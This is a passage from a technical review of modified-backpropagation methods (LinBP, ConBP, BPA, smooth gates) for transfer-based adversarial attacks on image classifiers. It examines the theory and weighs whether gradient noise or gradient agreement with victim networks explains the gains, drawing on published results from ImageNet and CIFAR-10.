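In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) ran the kind of controlled comparison that is missing for transfer, but they measured robustness. Each round of adversarial training first perturbs the training images to raise the network's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Both steps use a gradient, so a smooth gate can be used in either.

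They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single attack step at a budget of 4/255, then measured accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack at the same budget. They used the same smooth gate as ConBP, but with β = 10. All runs in the table used ReLU in the forward pass.

| Smooth gate in | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack step | 68.3% | 34.5% |
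| Weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both parts | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The weight update accounts for more of the improvement than the attack step, so the results are limited evidence about transfer attacks, which never update the surrogate's weights. When Xie and colleagues also used softplus in the forward pass, accuracy under attack rose from 36.9% to 38.7% and clean accuracy barely changed. The network learned with softplus from the start, so changing the forward pass did not damage it the way deleting ReLUs damaged VGG-19.

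SiLU, whose derivative is BPA's gate, did better still, with 42.3% accuracy under attack and 69.7% on clean images. All the functions in this comparison have continuous derivatives, but softplus and SiLU differ by 3.6 points under attack (calculated). As in the comparison of LinBP, ConBP and BPA, the function's exact shape seems to matter, not just its smoothness.

A further test is closer to a transfer attack because it changes only the attacker's gradient, not the trained network. Xie and colleagues ran single-step PGD against two trained ResNet-50s, using ReLU in the forward pass and the smooth gate in the backward pass. Accuracy fell from 16.9% to 12.9% on a normally trained network, and from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. The small effect on the second network fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robust networks have fewer linear pieces near an image. A smoother gate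 has less to correct if the perturbation crosses fewer gate boundaries.

A sharp but continuous gate can therefore help, at least in a white-box attack. The 4-point gain on the normally trained network is about the same as LinBP's in a similar test, where LinBP raised the success rate of a single-step attack on the surrogate ResNet-50 from 84.38% to 88.56% at ε = 0.03. But the two tests used different perturbation budgets, and LinBP changed only some ReLUs in the last eight residual blocks.

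Xie and colleagues also designed SmoothReLU, which could separate the effect of smoothness from that of gradient truncation. Like ReLU, it outputs 0 for negative inputs. For z ≥ 0 its derivative is αz/(1 + αz), which rises continuously from 0 towards 1. Using this derivative as the gate in a transfer attack would remove the jump at zero while still blocking gradients through inactive units. An improvement in transfer would support smoothness as a cause, while no improvement would point towards gradient truncation. None of the attacks described so far uses such a gate.

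They left max-pooling unchanged because modern networks rarely use it. This omission could weaken transfer attacks, because much of BPA's lead on ResNet-50 came from the pooling layer.

Smooth gates might help transfer simply by raising the surrogate's loss more efficiently, as they do in Xie and colleagues' single-step test. If so, taking more steps with the exact gradient should give much of the same benefit. In adversarial training, a second attack step gave part of it, adding 0.6 points of robustness compared with 1.5 for the smooth gate. LinBP's transfer results on ImageNet show the opposite pattern. Its gain on the victims was more than ten times as large with I-FGSM as with a single step, even though I-FGSM with the exact gradient already fooled the surrogate on every image, leaving little to gain on that network.

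## What has been proved about modified gradients

The theorems about LinBP and smooth gates describe how a modified gradient behaves on the surrogate. None of them includes a victim network, so any conclusion about transfer needs a further assumption.

### LinBP's convergence on the surrogate

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, compared LinBP with the exact gradient on a small random network. The network computes Vσ(Wx), with one layer of ReLUs and with independent standard Gaussian numbers in both weight matrices. The attack starts from an input x and tries to reach a target x*, which the paper calls the optimal adversarial example. It does this by lowering the loss

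L(x) = ½‖Vσ(Wx) − Vσ(Wx*)‖²

Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix of gates at x. The two gradients are

- exact: Wᵀ D(x) VᵀV (D(x)Wx − D(x*)Wx*)
- LinBP: Wᵀ VᵀV (D(x)Wx − D(x*)Wx*)

The only difference is the D(x) near the front. Averaged over the random weights, and leaving out a constant that both share, they become

- exact: x − x* + (1/π)·(Θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖)·sin Θ·x)
- LinBP: x − x*

where Θ is the angle between x and x* in radians. A step down LinBP's average gradient therefore heads straight for x*. The exact gradient gives x* too little weight because it ignores units that are closed at x but open at x*. At an angle of 90°, half of the units are open at x*, but only half of those are also open at x.

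For the theorem, Li and colleagues draw the entries of x* and of the starting point from normal distributions, with mean zero for the starting point, and assume a "reasonably small" step size. Write x(t) for the result of t steps with the exact gradient and x̃(t) for the result with LinBP. Then

E‖x* − x̃(t)‖₁ ≤ E‖x* − x(t)‖₁

so LinBP ends at least as close to the target on average, after any number of steps for which the step size is small enough.

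When x and x* are unit vectors at 90°, the exact gradient is proportional to 0.68x − 0.5x*, and LinBP's to x − x*. These two vectors have lengths 0.85 and 1.41 and a dot product of 1.18, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99. LinBP's gradient therefore points in almost the same direction as the exact gradient but is about 1.7 times as long. The table gives the same comparison at other angles, calculated from the formulas.

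| Angle between x and x* | Exact gradient | Length of LinBP's gradient, relative to the exact one | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 0.97x − 0.97x* | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.84x − 0.83x* | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 90° | 0.68x − 0.50x* | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| 150° | 0.84x − 0.17x* | 1.95 | 0.98 |

LinBP's advantage in these averages comes mostly from a longer step, but attacks that use only the sign of the gradient discard its length. Real attacks also turn the image vector by only a small angle, about 6° if a typical pixel value is 0.5 and the attack changes every pixel by 0.05. At that angle the formulas predict almost no difference between the two rules, yet LinBP nearly doubled the transfer success rate on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05.

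The proof also uses the average gradient at every step, as if the network's weights were randomly redrawn each time, but a real attack uses the same weights throughout. The step-size condition requires the accumulated gap between the two attacks to be smaller, at every step and for every pixel, than the distance LinBP still has to cover. No fixed step size guarantees this, because a random draw can place a pixel arbitrarily close to its target at the start. Li and colleagues note that the condition is more likely to hold when the attack takes few steps.

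### Simulations and trained networks

Li and colleagues simulated the attack with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, and averaged over ten random draws. LinBP came closer to x* than exact gradients did, and its gradients were about 1.65 times as long. It still came closer after they normalised the gradients, so longer steps don't fully explain its advantage.

The average gradient can't explain much of the behavior of a network this small. With 10 outputs, LinBP's gradient is always a combination of the same ten vectors in a 100-dimensional space, so its cosine with x − x* is typically at most about 0.32 (the square root of 10/100), whereas the average gradient has a cosine of 1. The budget of 0.25 is also mostly too small to reach the target, which differs from the starting point by about 2 per input on average (both figures are calculated). The simulation agrees with the theorem's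 inequality, but the reason must differ from the one in the proof.

They then attacked four trained CIFAR-10 networks using I-FGSM with steps of 2/255. The table gives success rates on the attacked network itself at ε = 0.05.

| Network | 5 steps, exact | 5 steps, LinBP | 10 steps, exact | 10 steps, LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 97.80% | 90.99% | 99.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.97% | 90.23% | 86.25% | 98.67% |
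| DenseNet-161 | 58.25% | 82.56% | 82.94% | 96.31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.88% | 99.85% | 98.56% | 100.0% |

These large gains are better evidence for LinBP as a white-box attack than the theorem is. But with 500 steps, both gradients reached 100%. LinBP needs fewer steps to get there, which matters little in a transfer attack that runs for hundreds of steps, such as Guo and colleagues' main ImageNet test.

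Li and colleagues conclude that gradient length does not affect these results, because I-FGSM normalises each step. They describe the normalisation as division by the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest entry. If they did this instead of taking signs, length could still matter, because small entries would stay small and a gradient with more even entries would produce a longer step overall.

The same paper has a matching theorem for training a one-layer network. In training, LinBP's advantage does seem to come from step length, since most of it disappeared when Li and colleagues normalised the gradients in a simulation. At ten times the usual learning rate, the small digit classifier LeNet-5 failed to train with LinBP but still trained with the exact gradient.

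Both theorems cover networks with a single layer of ReLUs, so they don't address errors that build up over many layers. LinBP can be the weaker attack even on the surrogate when it changes many ReLUs, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' tests on VGG-19.

### Smooth gates as averages over noise

Bengio and colleagues' result, that the sigmoid is the average of ReLU's hard gate under logistic noise, extends to ConBP at any β. Let ξ be logistic noise of scale 1/β, for which the probability that ξ ≤ u is 1/(1 + e^(−βu)). With ξ added to its input z, a ReLU has an open gate with probability

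P(z + ξ > 0) = 1 − P(ξ ≤ −z) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(βz)) = s(βz)

which is ConBP's gate. The noise has a standard deviation of π/(β√3), or about 3.6 at β = 0.5. At β = 10, which Xie and colleagues used in adversarial training, it is about 0.18. With the wider noise, a unit at −3 is open in 18% of draws, and with the narrower noise it is practically never open.

LinBP, the limit as β approaches zero, therefore corresponds to infinite noise, apart from the factor of one half.

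BPA's pooling rule has a similar interpretation with Gumbel noise, which often describes the largest of many random quantities. At scale 1/t, the probability that a draw is at most g is exp(−e^(−tg)). Add an independent draw to each value in the pooling window. The probability that a value v ends up largest is then

∫ t·e^(−t(y−v)) · exp(−Σ e^(−t(y−v′))) dy = e^(tv) / Σ e^(tv′)

where y runs over the possible winning totals and both sums run over every value v′ in the window. The right-hand side is BPA's softmax share, which is therefore the average of the hard pooling gate. The noise has a standard deviation of π/(t√6), or 0.13 at the setting for ResNet-50 (t = 10) and 1.3 at the setting for VGG-19 (t = 1). In the earlier window of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0, the runner-up wins 27% of draws at t = 10. The ReLU result is the special case of a window holding z and 0, because the difference between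 two independent Gumbel draws of the same scale is logistic.

Averaging over noise explains BPA's pooling rule but only part of its ReLU rule. A hard gate is always 0 or 1, so its average must lie between 0 and 1, but the SiLU derivative that BPA uses can fall below 0 or rise above 1. To see why, suppose a unit passes z on with probability s(z), the sigmoid of z, and otherwise outputs 0. Its average gate is s(z), and its average output is z·s(z), which is SiLU. The derivative of the average output is s(z) + z·s′(z), where s′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The first term is the average gate, and the second accounts for the effect of z on the probability that the gate opens. At z = −3, these terms are 0.05 and −0.14, which add up to the −0.09 in the table of gates.

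### What survives in a deep network

The interpretation of ConBP extends to any depth if the noise affects only the gates. Suppose the forward pass is clean and each gate in the backward pass has its own independent noise. The average of a product of independent random matrices is the product of their averages, so

E[W₁M₁W₂M₂W₃∇_f L] = W₁·E[M₁]·W₂·E[M₂]·W₃∇_f L

and the right-hand side is ConBP's gradient. ConBP, without LinBP's rescaling, therefore gives in one pass the average of many backward passes with randomly opened and closed gates. Wang and colleagues' restoring test used random gates in a similar way, but only for closed units.

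A more natural average would be the ordinary gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved that this average matches a softplus gradient in the simplest case. They studied explanation maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a classifier, and found that invisible changes to an image can redraw its map almost at will while the prediction stays the same. Their remedy is to compute the map on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. For a single unit g(x) = ReLU(w·x), with softplus version g_β, they proved that

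E[∇g(x − ε)] = ∇g_{β/‖w‖}(x)

where ε is logistic noise of scale 1/β along the direction of w. The length of w appears because the weights magnify the noise before it reaches the gate. Using the same β at every unit, as ConBP does, therefore matches a single level of image noise only if all the weight vectors are equally long.

Dombrowski and colleagues stress that the result holds for one layer only. In a deep network, the same image noise reaches many gates, so the gates are no longer independent. Suppose that two successive gates both have an input of 0 and that noise always moves both inputs in the same direction. Both gates are then open in half of the draws, so the path through them has an average weight of 0.5, whereas multiplying the gates' averages gives 0.25. Image noise also changes the activations and the loss gradient ∇_f L, both of which ConBP takes from the clean image.

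For deep networks, the evidence is that the softplus maps and the noise-averaged maps look alike and both are much less noisy than the plain gradient. The softplus map needs one forward and one backward pass, while the averaged map typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

They also proved a bound on how fast the gradient can turn. If two images have the same output in a softplus network whose gradient doesn't get too small, their gradients, scaled to length 1, differ by at most βC times the distance between the images along the surface of constant output. C is a constant that depends on the weights. A smaller β thus lowers the limit, which supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion about jumpy gradients. But an attack tries to change the output, so it leaves the surface where the bound applies. The bound also doesn't cover ConBP as people use it, because ConBP keeps ReLU in the forward pass and exact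 gates in the earlier layers, where the gradient can still jump.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) extends the argument to arbitrary networks, but only for gradients averaged over images with Gaussian noise. Its bound on the averaged gradient's sensitivity to small changes in the image falls as 1/σ², where σ is the noise level. It also points out that the plain gradient is already stable in regions where the network changes slowly, so smoothing has less to correct there.

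Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image improves transfer. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* tests the variance-reduced attack, which does this with Gaussian noise. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, the attack's average success rate on seven victim models was 69.9%, compared with 41.9% for PGD (both averages calculated). This makes it plausible that ConBP also gains from averaging, though the identities don't prove it.

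A proof would require the noise to match how a victim differs from the surrogate. If a victim's gates behaved like the surrogate's with independent noise added, and the two networks otherwise matched, ConBP's gradient would be the average gradient over possible victims. These assumptions might roughly hold for two copies of a network with slightly different weights, but they can't literally hold for a DenseNet victim and a ResNet-50 surrogate, because their units don't correspond one to one.

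### Interactions between perturbed pixels

The paper on twelve methods claims that LinBP, momentum, SGM, IAA and eight other attacks all reduce the interactions between perturbed pixels, and that smaller interactions are the essential reason why perturbations transfer better.

To define an interaction, let v(S) be the increase in the surrogate's loss when the attacker perturbs only the pixels in a set S. For two pixels a and b, the interaction is the average, over sets S of other pixels, of

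[v(S with a and b) − v(S with a)] − [v(S with b) − v(S)]

The interaction between pixels a and b measures how much more a raises the loss when b is also perturbed. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and perturbing a alone raises the loss by 1, b alone by 2, and both together by 5. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. In larger images, the interaction is averaged over sets S of other perturbed pixels, with every size of S counting equally. This weighting comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint reward among players.

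If the loss is close to quadratic around the image, the sum of all interactions in a perturbation δ is δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This sum includes a term for each pixel's interaction with itself. The proposition about LinBP is that this sum is no larger for LinBP's perturbation than for that of a multi-step attack with the exact gradient. It relies on several conditions:

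- The network separates only two classes, with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy loss.
- The loss is quadratic over the whole perturbation.
- The perturbation doesn't significantly change which gates are open.
- Both attacks take infinitely many tiny steps, without taking signs or clipping.
- The two perturbations have the same Euclidean length.

Under these conditions the result follows in a few lines, and it has little to do with LinBP. With fixed gates, the network's single output score is a linear function w·x plus a constant. If p is the predicted probability of one of the classes, the second derivatives of the loss are H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so

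δᵀHδ = p(1 − p)(w·δ)²

The exact gradient is always parallel to w, so the multi-step attack produces a perturbation parallel to w. This perturbation maximizes (w·δ)² among all perturbations of the same length, so no other perturbation of that length, including random noise, has larger interactions.

With w = (3, 4), p = 0.5 and perturbations of length 1, the multi-step attack gives δ = (0.6, 0.8), for which w·δ = 5 and the interaction sum is 6.25. The perturbation (0.8, −0.6) has an interaction sum of 0 but leaves the prediction unchanged. In this setting, smaller interactions mean a smaller effect on the surrogate's output. Restoring the sign function doesn't help, because ε·sign(w) also makes |w·δ| as large as the budget allows.

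The proposition assumes that gates stay fixed, which also conflicts with the convergence theorem. In that theorem, LinBP's advantage comes from units that are closed at the current input and open at the target. If no gates switched, the exact gradient would give the best direction for the whole attack, and LinBP could at most equal it on the surrogate. Fixed gates are a poor assumption for trained networks, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found many gate boundaries between an image and its perturbed version.

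The paper's explanation of why small interactions should help transfer also can't apply to the two-class networks for which it proves the LinBP result, because it requires more than one incorrect class. If the surrogate gives one incorrect class much more probability than the others, the attack pushes towards that class and may fail on a victim model that ranks a different incorrect class second. If the surrogate spreads probability more evenly among the incorrect classes, the attack mainly pushes away from the correct class, which should transfer better. The paper proves, under further assumptions, that these more even predictions give smaller interactions in a single-step attack.

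Other parts of the theory are less rigorous than the word "proving" in the title suggests. One theorem states that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step attacks. For perturbations of equal length, the paper "cannot fully prove" this, according to its appendix, and relies on a rough argument about the order of certain terms. The theorem matters because the paper combines it with an earlier finding that multi-step attacks transfer worse, though Guo and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10.

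The experiments support the general claim better than the proofs do. On 50 ImageNet images, the paper compared perturbations of equal length from two ResNets and two DenseNets, and found a strong negative correlation between interactions and the effect on victims. It also reports an attack that raises the loss while penalising interactions. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, this attack's average success on seven victims was 69.6%, compared with 41.9% for PGD (calculated, using the best of 100 steps for each figure). This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the attack manipulates the interactions, but the penalty may also alter other properties of the perturbation.

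In another test, the attack optimized only the penalty, without the loss term. The perturbations still transferred moderately well, which the quadratic theory can't easily explain. In that theory, if the interaction sum is zero, all class scores move by the same amount, so the surrogate's predictions don't change. The transfer probably depends on the higher-order terms and switching gates that the proofs leave out.

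The main text does not report interactions for LinBP. A direct test would compute them for LinBP, ConBP and the exact gradient at equal perturbation length, and check whether they predict transfer better than the surrogate's loss does.

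## Less gradient noise or closer agreement with other models: the measurements

Modified derivatives may work because they make the surrogate's gradient less noisy or because they bring it closer to the victim's gradient, and researchers can measure both effects. To measure noise, a researcher makes two copies of an image, adds a different small random change to each, and takes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients at the two copies. The similarity is near 1 if the gradient is steady and near 0 if it is mostly noise. To measure agreement, the researcher takes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, which requires access to both networks.

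### How the two explanations overlap

Removing noise can itself raise the cosine with the victim's gradient. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is the sum of a steady part a and a noise part n, where n varies between nearby copies of the image and is unrelated to the victim's gradient. Let c be the cosine between a and the victim's gradient, and let r be ‖n‖²/‖a‖². Averaging the gradient over m copies keeps a and divides the squared length of the noise by m. For an image with many pixels, the cosine with the victim's gradient is then about

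c / √(1 + r/m)

In a hypothetical example, the exact gradient has c = 0.30 and r = 9, so the noise is three times as long as the steady part. One replacement rule changes only r, lowering it to 3, and another changes only c, raising it to 0.47.

| Cosine with the victim's gradient | One gradient | Average of 20 | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Replacement that reduces noise | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
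| Replacement that improves agreement | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Less noise and closer agreement with other models would both raise a single gradient's cosine similarity to those models' gradients, so a higher cosine alone doesn't favour either explanation. Averaging several gradients can distinguish them. If the replacement works by reducing noise, averaging exact gradients should improve transfer about as much, and adding the replacement should then help little. If it works by increasing agreement, it should keep a higher cosine however many gradients are averaged.

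Low gradient noise is not enough for a good attack. Using the same direction for every image would remove all the noise but fool few victim models. LinBP moves towards this extreme as it changes more layers, and on VGG-19 it eventually fails even on its own surrogate.

### What agreement does for a single step

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a surrogate's gradient can raise a victim's loss. Write ĝ for the surrogate's gradient and g for the victim's, and suppose that the victim's loss is roughly linear over the perturbation. An attacker who may move the image by a Euclidean distance of ε goes straight along ĝ, and the victim's loss rises by

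Δℓ = ε · (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

The right-hand side is the rise from a white-box attack on the victim. Dividing the left-hand side by it gives

R = (ĝ·g)/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖)

which is the gradient agreement. With R = 0.2, a transfer attack achieves a fifth of the white-box rise in loss.

The surrogate affects this formula only through R, so in a single step, noise in the surrogate's gradient can weaken the attack only by lowering agreement. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but we don't yet know how much of any improvement in R comes from removing noise. Over many steps, noise could also weaken the attack by sending it along a poor path.

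The attacks on ReLU networks described so far limit the change to each pixel and use only the gradient's sign. For these, the fraction of the white-box rise becomes

Σ sign(ĝᵢ)·gᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|

where i runs over the pixels. It depends on how much of the victim's gradient lies at pixels where the two signs match. If g is (3, −1, 2) and ĝ is (0.1, 0.5, 4), the signs match at the first and third pixels, and the fraction is (3 − 1 + 2)/6 = 0.67. The ordinary cosine is only 0.52. A replacement derivative could therefore improve a sign-based attack without raising the cosine, and measurements should include both quantities.

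The linear approximation also ignores the victim's curvature. If the victim's gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, the loss rises by at least εR‖g‖ − Kε²/2, by a standard inequality. A given level of agreement therefore guarantees a smaller increase when the victim's gradient changes quickly, and smoothing the surrogate does not change the victim's curvature.

Demontis and colleagues defined two further quantities. One is the size of the victim's gradient, ‖g‖, since a victim with a large gradient is easier to fool whichever surrogate is used. The other, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at an attack point when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data. V differs from gradient noise, which is how much a single surrogate's gradient varies between neighbouring points.

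One of their experiments used handwritten 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the victim on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others, then attacked 1,000 test images. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and small ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each type of model had a strongly and a weakly regularised version. They report that attacks transfer better when the surrogate's gradients agree more closely with the victim's, and that strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss varies less, usually work better. This supports gradient agreement as a general predictor of transfer. But regularisation changes the whole model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of smoothness, and none of the models had a modified backward pass.

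### Smoothing the surrogate raises the cosine

The noise explanation has more direct support from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They suspected that two accurate networks have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, but that small local fluctuations, different in each network, turn their gradients away from each other. To remove the fluctuations, they replaced the surrogate's gradient with its average over copies of the image with Gaussian noise:

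G(x) = (1/m) Σ ∇L(x + ξᵢ), where each pixel of ξᵢ has standard deviation σ

They measured the cosine between this average and the victim's exact gradient on 5,000 ImageNet images, with σ = 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. One test used VGG-13 as the source and VGG-16 as the victim, and the other used DenseNet-121 as the source and VGG-13 as the victim. In both tests, the cosine rose steadily with m, as the formula c/√(1 + r/m) predicts for a noisy gradient.

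They also split the exact gradient of a ResNet-34 into a component along G and a remainder at right angles to it. For one image, a small step along either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small step along G also fooled a DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder left its prediction unchanged. Calling the remainder noise is slightly misleading, because it was a real weakness of the surrogate that the victim didn't share.

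The averaged gradient also transferred much better for the same number of gradient computations. Wu and colleagues compared 100 ordinary steps with five steps that each averaged 20 gradients, at a perturbation limit of 15/255. Over 20 pairs of surrogate and victim models, the average success rate rose from 47.4% to 71.6% (calculated). The smaller number of steps doesn't explain this gain, because ordinary attacks did worse with fewer steps in another of their tests. Attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images with five steps and 62.2% with 100, and in the reverse direction the rates were 15.9% with five steps and 24.1% with 100.

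Averaging didn't help every surrogate. On CIFAR-10, it raised single-step success from a ResNet-20 to a DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%. From LeNet, an old and much less accurate network, success on the same DenseNet rose only from 28.7% to 29.0%. Wu and colleagues think that LeNet's decision boundary differs too much from those of the accurate networks. In the formula, that would mean c is low, and averaging cannot raise the cosine above c. But LeNet is also shallow, so its gradient may have had little noise to remove.

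With σ = 15 and a budget of 15, a typical noisy copy is about as far from the image, in Euclidean distance, as a finished perturbation that moves every pixel by the full budget. Averaging over such copies therefore covers the whole region that the attack can reach. The best σ was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161, and very small values smoothed too little. Gradient variation over distances similar to the attack's seems to cause most of the harm to transfer. This is a broader claim than saying that the gradient jumps under tiny changes.

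Wu and colleagues also argue against agreement on the grounds that similarity between two models is symmetric and transfer isn't. Adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%. Similarity therefore can't be the only factor, but agreement could still be a major one, because the formula of Demontis and colleagues multiplies R by the size of the victim's gradient, which can differ between the two networks. A multi-step attack also passes through different images depending on which network supplies the gradients, and R can differ between those images.

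Theory adds little on this point. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proved that averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the gradient can change. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023), a paper on image augmentations, proves a similar result and extends it to other smooth noise distributions. This theorem, too, concerns only the surrogate.

### Averaging and modified derivatives together

If a replacement derivative works by removing gradient noise, it should add little to an attack that already removes the noise by averaging. Wang and colleagues' results for VMI-FGSM, which uses 20 random samples per step, allow a rough test of this.

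VMI-FGSM doesn't follow the averaged gradient directly. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), which introduced it, treats an attack like the training of a network by stochastic gradient descent and borrows the idea of variance reduction from there. The correction vₜ, the average gradient around the previous image minus the exact gradient there, is how the attack does this. Let gₜ be the exact gradient at step t and ḡₜ the average around the same image. With a momentum factor of 1, as Wang and colleagues used, and ignoring the rescaling of each gradient, the accumulated direction after steps 0 to T is

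g₀ + (g₁ + ḡ₀ − g₀) + … + (g_T + ḡ_{T−1} − g_{T−1}) = g_T + ḡ₀ + … + ḡ_{T−1}

All exact gradients except the last cancel, so the attack mostly follows averaged gradients. The right baseline is MI-FGSM, which is the same attack without the correction. A comparison with PGD would mix the effects of averaging and momentum.

The table gives averages over nine victims, calculated from the results of Wang and colleagues at ε = 8/255 with ten steps.

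| Surrogate and attack | Unmodified | Gain from LinBP | Gain from BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 17.6% | 11.7 points | 19.5 points |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 26.9% | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50, VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-50, SSA | 33.3% | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| VGG-19, PGD | 14.1% | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| VGG-19, MI-FGSM | 20.8% | −0.1 | 16.6 |
| VGG-19, VMI-FGSM | 35.2% | −1.0 | 14.2 |
| VGG-19, SSA | 30.3% | 2.1 | 15.7 |

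On ResNet-50, variance tuning, which averages exact gradients, adds 14.3 points to MI-FGSM, while LinBP adds 9.0. LinBP's gain falls to 4.0 points when the attack already uses variance tuning. The noise explanation predicts both results.

The smaller room for improvement over a higher baseline probably doesn't explain why LinBP's gain shrinks. SGM, which only shifts the balance between residual branches and skip connections, adds 7.9 points to MI-FGSM and 7.3 to VMI-FGSM (calculated). Part of LinBP's gain overlaps with the gain from averaging in a way that SGM's doesn't.

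LinBP adds nearly as much to SSA as to PGD, although SSA also averages 20 gradients. The small gain under VMI-FGSM therefore doesn't show that averaging gradients generally reduces LinBP's benefit. SSA's changes to the image's frequency content may average out a different part of the gradient's variation.

BPA's results are harder to explain by noise reduction alone. BPA still adds 12.3 points to VMI-FGSM on ResNet-50, and on VGG-19 it adds 14 to 17 points to every attack it is combined with. If BPA only removed noise that averaging also removes, its gain on VGG-19 should be smaller for attacks that already average gradients.

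However, a gain that remains after averaging gradients over 20 samples doesn't prove that BPA improves agreement with other models, because that averaging may leave a good deal of noise. Wu and colleagues tested attacks on six pairs of networks, and the average success rate was 58.2% with momentum, 69.8% with averaging over 20 samples, and 81.0% with both (calculated). Momentum also evens out the gradient, yet adding it to the averaging attack still raised the success rate by 11 points.

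A shrinking gain doesn't prove that noise was the problem either. Averaging over noisy copies also lets some gradient through closed ReLUs, as LinBP and the smooth gates do, so the truncation hypothesis also predicts that the gain would shrink.

### Fresh noise at every step

Guo and colleagues' results with a randomised PGD are harder to reconcile with the noise explanation. Their version adds randomness at every step, not only at the start, because they found that this helps transfer. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the table gives averages over five victim models and the gains calculated from them.

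| Budget | I-FGSM | Gain from LinBP | Randomised PGD | Gain from LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.03 | 22.18% | 24.1 points | 29.78% | 26.1 points |
| ε = 0.05 | 38.64% | 36.9 | 49.98% | 32.3 |
| ε = 0.1 | 63.08% | 33.8 | 77.42% | 20.1 |

At ε = 0.05, randomising PGD raises the exact gradient's success rate by 11 points, but LinBP still raises it further, from 49.98% to 82.27%. LinBP's gain is only slightly smaller than it is without randomness, and at ε = 0.03 it is no smaller. The larger drop in gain at ε = 0.1 is not very informative, because LinBP with randomised PGD already reaches 97.49% there, close to the maximum.

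This conflicts with the VMI-FGSM result, but the two tests differ. Randomised PGD takes the sign of a single noisy gradient at each step, whereas VMI-FGSM averages 20 gradients. Successive steps average out some of the noise, but not over all 300, because a pixel can cross its whole permitted range, from −0.05 to +0.05, in about 26 steps of 1/255. Its final value therefore depends mainly on the last few dozen signs. Guo and colleagues don't state how large the random changes were, and small ones would hardly smooth the gradient.

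Guo and colleagues also ran their attacks for more steps, which helps LinBP. At 8/255, the budget Wang and colleagues used, LinBP raised the success rate of Guo and colleagues' PGD from 29.92% to 55.92%, a gain of 26.0 points. On the same five victim architectures, it raised that of Wang and colleagues' ten-step PGD from 24.0% to 40.5%, a gain of 16.6 points (calculated). Wang and colleagues therefore tested LinBP with VMI-FGSM in a setting where LinBP helps less.

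The two papers can also be compared at similar amounts of computation. Ten steps of VMI-FGSM need about 210 gradient computations, and the attack reached 53.1% (calculated) on the same five architectures with exact gradients. Guo and colleagues reached 55.92% with LinBP, using roughly 300 gradient computations. With this much computation, averaging exact gradients seems to work about as well as LinBP, though the two groups used different images and perhaps different copies of the networks.

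The measurements do not include a test of LinBP with both many steps and many samples per step. If LinBP still gained around 26 points in that test, ordinary gradient noise could not explain the gain.

### Borrowing the victim's gates

Agreement can be studied more directly by giving the surrogate parts of the victim's gradient. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this with ten pairs of VGG-19 networks in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. They first measured the cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients during I-FGSM. After some initial steps, it fell as the attack continued, so a surrogate gradient that aligns with the victim's at the original image can align much less by the end.

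The gradient above a chosen layer depends on the gates and, through ∇_f L, on the predicted probabilities. Li and colleagues replaced the surrogate's gates, its probabilities, or both with the victim's. Either replacement made transfer much more successful. Replacing the probabilities helped more in the early steps, but replacing the gates helped slightly more by the end.

The result identifies mismatched gates as a source of disagreement, and LinBP and the smooth gates both replace the original gates. Li and colleagues point out that LinBP doesn't change the difference in probabilities. It also doesn't reproduce the victim's gates, since it opens even those that are closed in both networks, so the experiment doesn't show that LinBP brings the gradients closer. Swapping gates also assumes that units in the same position do the same job in both networks, which is doubtful if the networks were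 trained from different random initializations.

Their own attack, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), provides a case where agreement and transfer did rise together. It shrinks the change in a middle layer's activations before passing them to the upper layers. With h(x) for the activations of the original image, h(x′) for those of the perturbed image and γ > 1, the upper layers receive

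h(x) + (h(x′) − h(x))/γ

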